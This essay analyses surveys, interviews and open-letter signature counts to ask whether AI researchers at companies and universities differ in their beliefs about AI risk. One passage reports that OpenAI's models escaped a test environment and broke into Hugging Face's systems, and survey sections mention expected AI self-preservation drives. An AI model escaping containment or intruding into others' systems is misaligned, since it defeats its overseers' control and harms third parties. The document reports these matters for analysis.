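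However, equal medians are weak evidence of equal beliefs. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a median doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from it. If 45 percent of academics and 33 percent of industry researchers gave extinction at least a 10 percent chance, both medians could still be 5 percent. That 12-point gap would be about the size of the one found among toxicologists. Grace and colleagues also don't give the number of people in each sector for this comparison. They have released the anonymized answers, so if those include sector, someone could quickly calculate the share in each sector who gave extinction at least a 10 percent chance.

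The medians did differ between other groups of respondents. On the extinction questions, the median was 10 percent for researchers who took their first degree in Asia and 5 percent for those who studied in Europe or North America. It was 9 percent for people who had thought a lot about the subject and 5 percent for those who had thought little. The second comparison needs some caution, because the paper's results by amount of thought are inconsistent. On the question about long-run outcomes, one table shows that 71 percent of the people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10 percent, but the next table lists a median of 5 percent for people who had "thought more". If these are the same people, their median should be above 10 percent.

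### Did worried people answer more often?

Critics distrust this survey partly because of who ran it. AI Impacts, which runs the series, studies the long-term effects of AI, and the survey's funders included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on reducing AI risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the survey to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear war. This is the accusation about business models applied to the people who run surveys, and it could equally be made against the UCL team, who write that the focus on existential risk crowds out more immediate harms. The design of each survey is a better guide to its reliability than the motives of the people who ran it.

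AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the design. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. The strongest point is that people who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines, a group that would not include activists who rushed to take part, also had a median of 5 percent.

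AI Impacts also criticizes the UCL survey for a response rate of 4 percent, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent. Both are correct, because the higher figure includes all 7,595 people who started the survey and the lower one includes only the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed. Another 1,058 people finished the survey, but the team excluded them because they had not ticked a consent box. Using the lower figure, the UCL response rate is less than a third of the AI Impacts rate, and the UCL team did not pay participants.

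The defence works for the overall median but leaves a problem for comparisons between employers. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents, and found that industry researchers were only 61 percent as common among the respondents. For example, if they made up 30 percent of nonrespondents, they would make up about 18 percent of respondents. Industry researchers may just have been busy, or less motivated by $50. But nobody knows whether those who replied think like those who didn't, and a high response rate among academics wouldn't show whether they do.

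### How 3 percent and 38 percent fit together

The same researcher could easily contribute to both the UCL result, which seems to show that hardly any researchers take extinction seriously, and the AI Impacts result, which seems to show that a large minority do. For example, she might think AI will probably do more good than harm, see a 10 percent chance that it ends in disaster many decades from now, and worry most about criminals using it next year. She would be among the 97 percent in the UCL survey and the 38 percent in the AI Impacts survey.

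There is good evidence that many researchers see both benefits and serious risks in AI. In the AI Impacts survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Of all respondents, 86 percent said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next 30 years, more than for any other danger listed. The UCL respondents also put misuse and misinformation near the top of their concerns. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which about 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits.

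The two groups of respondents also differ somewhat. The UCL list included people who apply AI in other sciences, and social scientists who study it, while the AI Impacts list included only authors at specialist venues. This might explain part of the difference between the headline results, but the surveys' questions are so different that they could explain all of it.

To find out whether university and industry researchers differ in their beliefs about AI risk, it is more useful to ask how likely they think a risk is than which risk worries them most. Working at a company could double researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction, even if misuse remained their greatest worry.

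### Smaller surveys and a new majority

Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 1,013 AI experts covered only people in the United States, which limits the effect of differences between countries. Experts at universities were less confident than those at private companies that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. This finding concerns trust, and company staff were partly judging their own employers. A person can trust those employers and still think the technology is dangerous.

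The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 to survey the same experts repeatedly. In its first report, the institute reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Most of those forecasts were about how fast AI would advance and spread, so they relate only indirectly to risk. The exact wording of the questions also matters when interpreting the results. The institute asked members to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each of several scenarios as the closest to reality. The average prediction for the rapid-progress scenario was 23 percent. The institute first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected its report after critics objected.

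An older survey suggests how much results vary for reasons unrelated to employers. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, drew on a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. According to Grace and colleagues, 524 of the 2,652 people invited took part, all of whom had published at one of two leading conferences, and their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. The AI Impacts surveys, which used the same two conferences until 2023, found a median of 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The two teams asked similar people about the same outcome and got medians three points apart, while the 2023 medians for industry and academia were equal.

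Opinion may have shifted since the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 35 percent said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 39 percent preferred faster progress. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Some of this difference of at least 15 points may come from the wording, because the AI Impacts question concerned AI progress in general and offered no option to stop.

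A majority among all researchers also doesn't show that most company staff agree. Suppose 52 percent of a sample wanted to slow down, and 77 percent of the sample worked at universities, as in UCL's. That majority could consist of 56 percent of the academics and only 40 percent of everyone else. Without figures for each type of employer, the result describes the profession as a whole and provides no evidence about business models.

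### What "industry" hides

Even a survey that clearly separated university researchers from industry researchers would not test the main prediction, because "industry" includes Anthropic, banks that use AI to detect fraud, and carmakers that train cameras to recognize pedestrians. These firms have different reasons to want the public worried or calm, and most have no stake in whether governments license the largest models.

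Pooling closed developers with other firms can hide a large gap. Suppose 40 percent of academics think AI has at least a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. Suppose also that the figure is 60 percent among staff at closed developers, as we would expect from Ng's argument, and 38 percent at all other firms. If staff at closed developers make up a tenth of the industry respondents, the industry average is about 40 percent, the same as among academics. Equal medians of 5 percent are therefore no evidence against the prediction for closed developers or the one for open-weight developers.

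The same arithmetic limits what anyone could learn from the existing data. If a tenth of the roughly 800 firm-based respondents in the UCL survey worked at frontier companies, that would be 80 people. On a question that divides opinion evenly, a group of 80 would be large enough to reliably detect a difference from the academics only if the difference were about 16 percentage points or more. Separating open-weight from closed developers would make the groups even smaller.

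Asking people to name their employer might deter the staff researchers need to reach. A survey could instead ask whether the employer trains its own large models, whether it publishes their weights, and how it funds the work. Those answers would identify few individuals and would directly match the codes for release policy and funding source.

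## Small studies of staff at frontier companies

The large surveys included too few people at frontier companies to reveal much about them as a group. Some researchers have approached such employees directly, getting longer answers from far fewer people.

The earliest interviews were mostly about the pace of research. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined, in March 2024, a company with 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The study included nobody from outside such companies to compare them with. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* draws on conversations with eight researchers.

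### The 2025 interviews

Field and colleagues came closer to a comparison, since their 25 interviewees included seven people at frontier companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. They had invited 182 researchers, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviews covered AI that does AI research, particularly *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs a better successor, which then designs an even better one.

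Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This limits how much the groups can have differed, because even if all five who didn't name it were academics, the other four of the nine academics must have. The setting probably also raised the total somewhat, since people who have just spent most of an hour discussing one danger are likely to rank it highly.

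The groups differed more clearly over whether anyone knows how to automate AI research. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement of existing methods. Academics' views ranged more widely, and several thought that major obstacles remained. Former company staff had mixed views. In a later account of the interviews, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) reports that 12 of the 21 people who clearly addressed the question expected scaling to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and a researcher at a frontier company rejected the "all or nothing view" and expected gradual change.

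Those who expressed little concern about the risk were mostly academics, and they usually pointed to technical limits, such as shortages of computing power or data. But at least 11 of the 25 interviewees both voiced doubts about explosive growth and named automated research as a leading risk, since 16 did the first and 20 did the second. Many were worried about something less dramatic than a runaway process. Eighteen thought automation would make other AI risks worse, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

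The interviewers also asked about *red lines*, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Participants were split, and Field and colleagues don't link either side to a type of employer in their discussion. One researcher at a frontier company called verification "a nightmare", and another thought that any threshold set now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. These objections suit an employer that doesn't want anyone to halt its work. However, a former company researcher also found fixed limits too rigid, and a forecaster at a nonprofit argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the real danger. Company researchers could therefore have reached these objections without being influenced by their employer's interest, though that interest may have made the objections more attractive.

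### How the participants explained the divide

Company researchers attributed much of the difference to what they had seen. One former frontier researcher said that people inside the labs remember the old arguments for why progress would stall, and remember that "they just turned out to be false". One current employee said that leaders bring up the worries themselves and "encourage us to think about them". Another said that even colleagues who don't believe in AGI discuss these questions at work.

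Academics described different habits. A professor called scepticism part of academic culture, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A doctoral student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, traces this caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because it had promised too much. Academics learned to value rigorous results over predictions.

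Another explanation is selection, as some company staff said that "deep believers" often leave academia for frontier labs. More sceptical participants gave a financial explanation, saying that the labs have a reason to over-promise because they answer to investors rather than peer reviewers.

Each side favours an explanation that flatters it. Company staff attribute their beliefs to evidence that outsiders haven't seen, while sceptics attribute those beliefs to the companies' need for money. If the staff are right, academics should move towards their view as capable models reach the public. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* gives weak evidence of this, describing academics in late 2026 as only "a bit more cautious" about the future because so many capabilities already exist. This is one person's impression, and academics might have changed their minds for other reasons.

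Financial incentives explain the interview results less well than they seem to. A company that wants investment has a reason to tell people that its models will soon do research, but it doesn't necessarily want them to think the models will be dangerous. The groups differed most clearly about the path to automation, and ordinary hype could produce that difference without the fear-mongering that Andrew Ng and David Sacks alleged.

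Country may also explain some of the divide. A professor from China told the interviewers that people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies just wanted "to use AI to make some money". Participants from Germany and Britain described similar scepticism in Europe. The five companies that counted as frontier in this study are all American-owned, so comparing their staff with academics from several countries partly means comparing Silicon Valley with other places.

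### What seven people and nine people can show

As an invented example, suppose that all seven company researchers and five of the nine academics were worried about some risk. The gap would be 44 percentage points, about three to four times the gap of 10 to 15 points to look for, based on the toxicology surveys.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, asks how often chance would produce a split this uneven. Of the 16 people, 12 are worried and four are not. If employers made no difference, the four unworried people could be any four of the 16, and there are 1,820 ways to choose them. In 126 of these, all four are academics, as in the example. In another 35, all four work at companies, which is an even less likely result in the opposite direction, so a two-sided test counts it too:

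*p = (126 + 35) ÷ 1,820 ≈ 0.09*

This large gap would not be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but that isn't evidence that there is no gap. If the seven were a random sample, the true share of worried company researchers could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 100 percent, and the share among academics anywhere from 21 to 86 percent. Both shares could be 70 percent, or the true gap could be larger than the one in the example. A study would need 30 to 40 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference between 90 and 60 percent.

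The actual result cannot have been much more decisive. If 20 of 25 people named automated research as a leading risk, the company researchers' largest possible lead is seven of seven against four of nine academics, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. If one more academic had named it, the p-value would be 0.09.

The test also assumes that each group is a random sample, and these groups were not. Field and colleagues found seven participants through published papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement and eight through conference workshops. They found the other ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), which trains AI safety researchers and funded the study. Company staff who know people in AI safety are probably more worried than their colleagues, and academics who write about self-improving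 AI have probably thought about it more than other academics. Both groups may therefore have been unusually engaged with the subject, which could have widened or narrowed the gap between them.

The interviewers asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, and tried to include contrarians. This is a sensible way to collect the full range of arguments, but it makes the proportions less meaningful.

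Then there is the question of who decided what each person thought. Field developed the themes and tagged the transcripts alone, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. For the charts that compare groups, the team had Anthropic's Claude sort the participants' positions into categories. The example prompt in the paper includes the participant's type of organization. Claude could therefore have read an ambiguous answer one way from a company researcher and another way from a professor. Removing that label would have been easy, and a future study should do it. (It might also choose a model whose maker doesn't employ some of the participants.)

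Such judgments matter in groups this small, where moving one person changes a group's result by 11 to 14 percentage points. They can also be difficult to make. In one passage of the paper, all but one participant acknowledge that AI could improve itself autonomously, while in another, two clearly dismiss the idea of recursive self-improvement.

### Safety researchers, academics and industry

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sent a survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10 percent (111 people) responded. Of these, two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. As in the larger surveys, "industry" includes any company, not just frontier ones.

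Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table lists average ratings for five of the nine statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
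| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, with small differences in both directions. Industry staff were slightly more inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but also less inclined to call safety work a waste of time. The groups were even smaller than one would infer from the percentages. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are consistent with a group of seven people, and all nine industry averages with a group of 14. With 14 industry respondents and about 55 academics, the difference of 0.3 in the first row has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 0.7.

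The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is far too large to be due to chance. But most of the safety researchers came from a single Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey, and people apply for such fellowships because they already worry about AI risk.

Field found two clusters of opinion. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the danger. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

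Respondents who knew more about safety research were less likely to hold the first view. For example, 15 percent of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) thought we could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, staff at a company where everyone discusses these ideas at work could become more worried without any financial motive.

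That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. People who knew about instrumental convergence (the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as survival) were more likely to reject the claim that risks are overstated, but the correlation was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Safety researchers were the best informed and the most worried, so a handful of them could produce much of the correlation. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety.

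The survey also included a small experiment in which Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction, and then asked for their ratings again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This suggests that a single good argument changes few minds, but it doesn't refute the familiarity explanation, because a few minutes of reading is a weak substitute for years of conversation at work.

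### OpenAI's staff in 2021

An older survey deliberately recruited from the safety community. In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff were known for their high estimates of the danger from AI, put two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. They included staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres. Forty-four replied, but none named DeepMind as their employer and 17 named no employer.

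For one question, respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The average answer was 40 percent and the median was 30 percent. Respondents who named OpenAI as their affiliation gave an average of 21 percent, compared with 80 percent for those who named MIRI.

OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for almost a year by then, while MIRI had no model to sell. If a commercial interest in fear mainly drove such estimates, OpenAI respondents should have given higher ones than MIRI respondents. This is a weak test, because MIRI attracts people who already think the danger is extreme, and the OpenAI respondents worked on long-term risk and were not typical employees.

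The overall average also depended on who replied. Only five respondents named MIRI, but without them the average would have been about 35 percent instead of 40. A similar survey of 75 people, published soon afterwards, included only one person who named MIRI. Its median estimate for an existential catastrophe caused by AI was 10 percent. However, it used a different definition and had people choose from a list of answers, 14 of them below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have nudged them towards low numbers.

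### Anthropic surveys its own employees

By October 2026, Anthropic had run a much larger survey of its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared them with US adults. *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts the number of staff surveyed at 1,334, so sample size is no longer a problem.

| Expectation or experience | Anthropic staff | US comparison group |
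|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% of adults |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of adults who use AI at work |

These differences are far larger than those between universities and industry in the big surveys, but they compare employees with the general public. Many academics who study AI might also expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The published findings cover capabilities and jobs but include no estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Employees may also be careful about what they tell their employer, although it isn't obvious which answers Anthropic's staff would think the company wanted.

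The most useful result for studying risk beliefs is that, among both Anthropic's staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The link was very similar in strength in the two groups. The groups differed much more about what AI would soon be able to do than about how those abilities would affect jobs.

The same might be true of catastrophic risk. One way to test this is to ask researchers at companies and universities to forecast AI's capabilities and estimate the danger. If company staff were more worried overall, but no more worried than academics who expected equally fast progress, the disagreement would be mainly about the pace of AI. If they were more worried than those academics too, something else about the staff or their employers would have to explain the difference.

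## Counting open-letter signatures by employer

The surveys and interviews reached few people at frontier companies and rarely reported which company each of them worked for. Open letters can fill that gap, because hundreds of staff may sign and most lists give each signer's employer. Their weakness is that the people who don't sign have told us nothing. To compare employers of different sizes, an analyst can calculate a *signature rate* for each:

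*signature rate = staff who signed ÷ staff who could have signed*

Both numbers are harder to find than they look. "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development, is a good example because so many people signed it.

### Copying and cleaning the list

The list kept growing, so a count by employer needs a fixed date. The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy on July 28, the day of publication (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It had 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 were anonymous. Two days later, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported 1,273 "verified signatories", and by August 2 Willison gave the total as 1,324.

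On the first day, akrolsmir counted 533 signers from Anthropic (47 percent), 330 from OpenAI (29 percent), 191 from Google (17 percent) and 62 from Meta (5 percent). These totals leave out three leaders whose entries name their employers slightly differently: Wojciech Zaremba of the "OpenAI Foundation", Jasjeet Sekhon of "Google DeepMind" and Shengjia Zhao of "Meta AI". Including them raises the totals to 331 for OpenAI, 192 for Google and 63 for Meta. The other 15 signers include six people from Thinking Machines, three from a company called Inherent, and one each from Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral.

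As of July 28, Anthropic was closed, while OpenAI and Google were mixed. Meta also counts as closed because it did not resume publishing weights until August. Under this coding, 596 signers worked at closed developers and 523 at mixed ones. Hardly anyone on the list worked for a company that mainly publishes its weights, so the signatures can't be used to test the prediction that staff at open-weight developers worry less.

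### Choosing a denominator

On the evening of July 28, the AI researcher Andrew Trask calculated signature rates by dividing each company's signers by the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces his figures of 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for "Google / DeepMind". Trask counted signers by searching the letter's web page for each company's name. This can count a signer twice if their comment also names the company, which may be why he found 350 people from OpenAI when the saved list has 331.

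The table combines the corrected counts from the saved list with Trask's LinkedIn numbers. Everyone at Anthropic and OpenAI counts as AI staff, since those companies work only on AI.

| Employer | Signers | All staff | Rate | AI staff | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 331 | 10,473 | 3.2% | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 192 | About 190,000 | 0.1% | 10,219 (DeepMind) | 1.9% |
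| Meta | 63 | About 75,000 | 0.08% | 3,000 (assumed) | 2.1% |

The company-wide staff numbers for Google and Meta are round figures based on general knowledge. An error of 10,000 in either would still leave the rate close to 0.1 percent. The number of AI staff at Meta is an assumption, included only to show the arithmetic.

Google's rate is almost 19 times higher with DeepMind's staff as the denominator than with the whole company's, but neither denominator is quite right. Most of Google's employees sell advertising, run data centres or maintain products that have little to do with frontier AI, and many may never have heard of the letter. However, dividing all 192 signatures by DeepMind's staff counts some signatures from elsewhere in Google. Most of the Google signers gave their employer simply as "Google", and at least one worked for Google Cloud as a security chief for media companies.

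When an employer's headcount is unknown, an analyst can calculate what headcount would change its rank. Meta had 63 signers. Its signing rate would equal Anthropic's if about 660 of its staff could have signed, OpenAI's if about 2,000 could have, and Google DeepMind's if 3,400 could have. Meta could therefore plausibly rank second, third or fourth.

OpenAI's second place is also less certain than it looks in the table. LinkedIn counts include people who have left and not updated their profiles, and DeepMind's may include staff from other parts of Google. If DeepMind's true count were about 6,100 instead of 10,219, Google's rate would equal OpenAI's. The list also grew by 190 names between July 28 and August 2. If all of them had come from Google, its rate would have risen to 3.7 percent.

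Anthropic's lead is much more secure. If all 190 late signers had worked for OpenAI, its rate would still have been only 5 percent. The first-day rates would be equal if only about 3,500 of OpenAI's listed employees had been eligible to sign while everyone at Anthropic was. Both companies employ recruiters and salespeople, some of whom signed. Excluding all such employees would probably raise both rates without changing which is higher.

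Companies' securities filings are a better source of staff numbers than LinkedIn because companies face legal penalties for misstating facts in them. But the headcount has to date from the same time as the signatures. Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, on October 26. People who joined between July and October could not have signed as employees on the first day, so an October headcount would make the company's July signing rate look too low.

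### Who could sign, and who was asked

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter's official page, describes the signers as "employees of frontier AI companies". The organizers evidently interpreted that phrase broadly, because the first-day list includes someone from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and one anonymous person from Mistral.

Mistral's staff could therefore sign, though a single signature doesn't show how many of them knew about the letter. Nobody from Nvidia signed, but the organizers may not have thought of a chipmaker as a frontier AI company, so Nvidia's absence shouldn't count as support for the prediction that chip sellers' employees worry less. The absence of xAI, now part of SpaceX, is more interesting because xAI clearly builds frontier models. thezvi calls it the one conspicuous gap. But xAI's staff may have feared their employer's reaction, or the organizers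 may have had no contacts there.

Researchers at Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had little reason to petition the US government, whatever they thought about AI risk, so country is a confounder here too.

The organizers' contacts probably mattered at the large American companies as well. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter. The letter circulated among staff before publication, so people with friends in AI safety were more likely to see it in time to sign. thezvi also thinks the organizers focused on senior people, since far more than 4 percent of the best-known researchers signed.

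A signature rate therefore combines three things:

*signature rate = share who heard of the letter × share of those who agreed with it × share of those who were willing to sign*

Only the middle term, the share of staff who agreed with the letter among those who had heard of it, is about beliefs. As an invented example, suppose that 60 percent of Anthropic's staff heard of the letter in time, 40 percent of those agreed with it, and 40 percent of those who agreed signed. That gives 9.6 percent, Anthropic's actual rate. If the shares at OpenAI were 40, 40 and 20 percent, the result would be 3.2 percent, OpenAI's actual rate. In this example, staff who heard of the letter were equally likely to agree with it at both companies, yet Anthropic's signature rate is three times OpenAI's.

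At every company in the table, more than 90 percent of the staff did not sign. If all of Anthropic's signers agreed with the letter, between 9.6 and 100 percent of its staff agreed with it. On the same assumption, the range for OpenAI is 3.2 to 100 percent. Statistical tests don't help here because they deal with chance differences between random samples, and the signers were self-selected.

### What the signers agreed to

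The signers said there was a "real risk" that AI's capabilities would develop faster than people could understand or control them. They gave no probability and did not mention extinction. They asked for research and diplomacy that would make it possible to slow development later.

Many apparently wanted that option only as a precaution. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that he had talked to many of the signers and that "they don't want a pause". The comments that 70 of them left on the first day show how far apart they were:

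| Signer | Employer | View in the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Edwards-Appell | Anthropic | Building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them is "insane and suicidal" |
| Jeremy Hadfield | Anthropic | The present pace is not yet dangerous, but AI-assisted research could make it so |
| Leo Gao | OpenAI | Companies and countries must slow down together "to survive" |
| Joseph Krisciunas | OpenAI | A conflicted endorsement from someone firmly opposed to regulatory capture |
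| Danny Sawyer | Google | Slowing AI could do more harm than good, so any attempt needs careful planning |
| Swante Scholz | Google | His own company may be adding to a race that makes catastrophe more likely |
| Nate Kratzer | Meta | Good outcomes are the most likely, but the risk of catastrophe deserves serious attention |
| Michael Tontchev | Meta | Superhuman AI will probably arrive in 3 to 10 years, before people are ready to control it |

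The two people from Anthropic disagree about as much as people from different companies do. These eight people are not a representative sample, but their views are enough to show that we can't infer a risk estimate from a signature.

Timing also affected the total. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited the break-in as a warning sign in his comment. Some people who signed on July 28 might not have signed at the start of the month.

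### The price of signing

Signing was easier at some companies than others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed along with several of the company's co-founders, and the company endorsed the letter. An employee there could sign without fear of embarrassing the boss, and perhaps in the hope of pleasing him. At Meta, Zhao and Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research, signed, but Mark Zuckerberg complained the same day that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports. Even if the two workforces held equally strong beliefs, different shares of them would probably sign.

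But company support can't fully explain Anthropic's lead. OpenAI also endorsed the letter, and its chief scientist and chief research officer signed it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If leaders' approval were enough to produce signatures, OpenAI's rate should have been closer to Anthropic's. But Altman was not on the first-day list, and staff may have paid more attention to that than to a press statement.

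The share of signers who stayed anonymous roughly measures how exposed people felt. It was about a third at Google, about a quarter at Anthropic, and under a fifth at OpenAI and Meta. Google's staff may have been more nervous about signing. If so, more of those who agreed with the letter may not have signed at all, and Google's signing rate would understate their agreement.

Meta doesn't fit that explanation very well. Its chief executive was the most openly hostile to this kind of warning, yet 52 of its 63 signers gave their names. Perhaps the only employees who signed were those who felt strongly enough not to mind being named. The comments are consistent with this, since at least 12 of Meta's signers, nearly a fifth, wrote one, while no more than one in 20 of Anthropic's did. The organizers may also have asked Meta's signers for comments to show that support went beyond Anthropic and OpenAI.

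### The jobs of Meta's signers

Differences in signature counts between companies could also reflect differences in the jobs their researchers do. Field's survey found that people who work on AI safety tend to be worried about AI, so a company with a large safety team will produce more signatures even if its other researchers are no more worried than those elsewhere.

Meta has few enough signatories on this list to check by hand. Of the 51 people who gave their names and listed their employer as "Meta", ten have "safety" or "security" in their job titles. Adding titles that mention alignment, risk or preparedness brings the total to 13, about a quarter. Nine of the 51 gave no title, so the true share could be higher. It would also rise if the count included people who evaluate models, some of whom test for dangerous abilities.

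Safety staff surely make up much less than a quarter of Meta's workforce, so they were overrepresented. But most of the named signers with titles had other jobs, so concern at Meta was not confined to safety staff. These other signers included software engineers, a data scientist, a network engineer, a content producer and an engineer at Reality Labs, Meta's headset division.

Doing the same for Anthropic would be difficult because many of its signers gave no title or the title "Member of Technical Staff", which the company uses for people with very different jobs. If signers of a future letter chose their role from a short list, an analyst could compare people in the same role across employers, such as safety researchers or people who train models.

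### Checking against a letter on military use

Google's low rate might have nothing to do with AI risk if its employees seldom sign letters of any kind. An earlier letter provides a check. In February 2026, while the US military was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, employees of Google and OpenAI published "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their own companies to refuse the same demands. Early press counts gave more than 300 signers from Google and more than 60 from OpenAI, a ratio of about five to one.

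Comparing the same two companies across two letters has a great advantage, which is that the headcounts cancel out as long as they didn't change much in between. Among the pacing letter's first-day signers, Google's staff were outnumbered by OpenAI's, 192 to 331. Dividing one ratio by the other gives:

*(192 ÷ 331) ÷ (300 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.12*

If Google signers had outnumbered OpenAI signers by five to one, as they did in the early counts for the military letter, the pacing letter would have had about 1,650 signers from Google. Those early counts are approximate, and people continued to sign the military letter afterward. Still, the five-to-one ratio would have to be wrong by a factor of more than eight for the difference between the two letters to disappear.

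Google's employees are clearly willing to sign letters, and they already had a tradition of organizing over military work. In 2018, thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. The February letter may also have spread far beyond DeepMind, because an advertising engineer can object to surveillance without having any opinion about self-improving AI. The two letters would then have had different groups of eligible signers, and the headcounts would no longer cancel out when the letters are compared.

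The comparison rules out a general reluctance to sign open letters as the main reason for Google's low rate. It doesn't show whether Google's staff worry less about losing control of AI than OpenAI's do, or whether fewer of them heard about the pacing letter. The February letter expressed sympathy for Anthropic's staff and wasn't meant for them to sign, so it can't be used to check their much higher rate.

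### Earlier letters

Two older letters contained different requests, and each comes closer than the pacing letter to measuring one part of what a researcher would want to know.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed when it appeared, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and many academics. Unlike the signers of the pacing letter, they explicitly endorsed the idea that extinction was a serious possibility. But the organizers sought out prominent people, so the share of a company's employees who signed would depend more on how many prominent people it employed than on how worried its staff were.

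Two months earlier, another open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who signed it. The company leaders who signed in May probably objected to a pause but not to a warning that carried no restrictions, since they are unlikely to have first recognized the danger of extinction between the two letters. People can also sign a document about AI safety without fearing extinction. Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic of existential risk, agreed to the 2017 Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines for developing AI.

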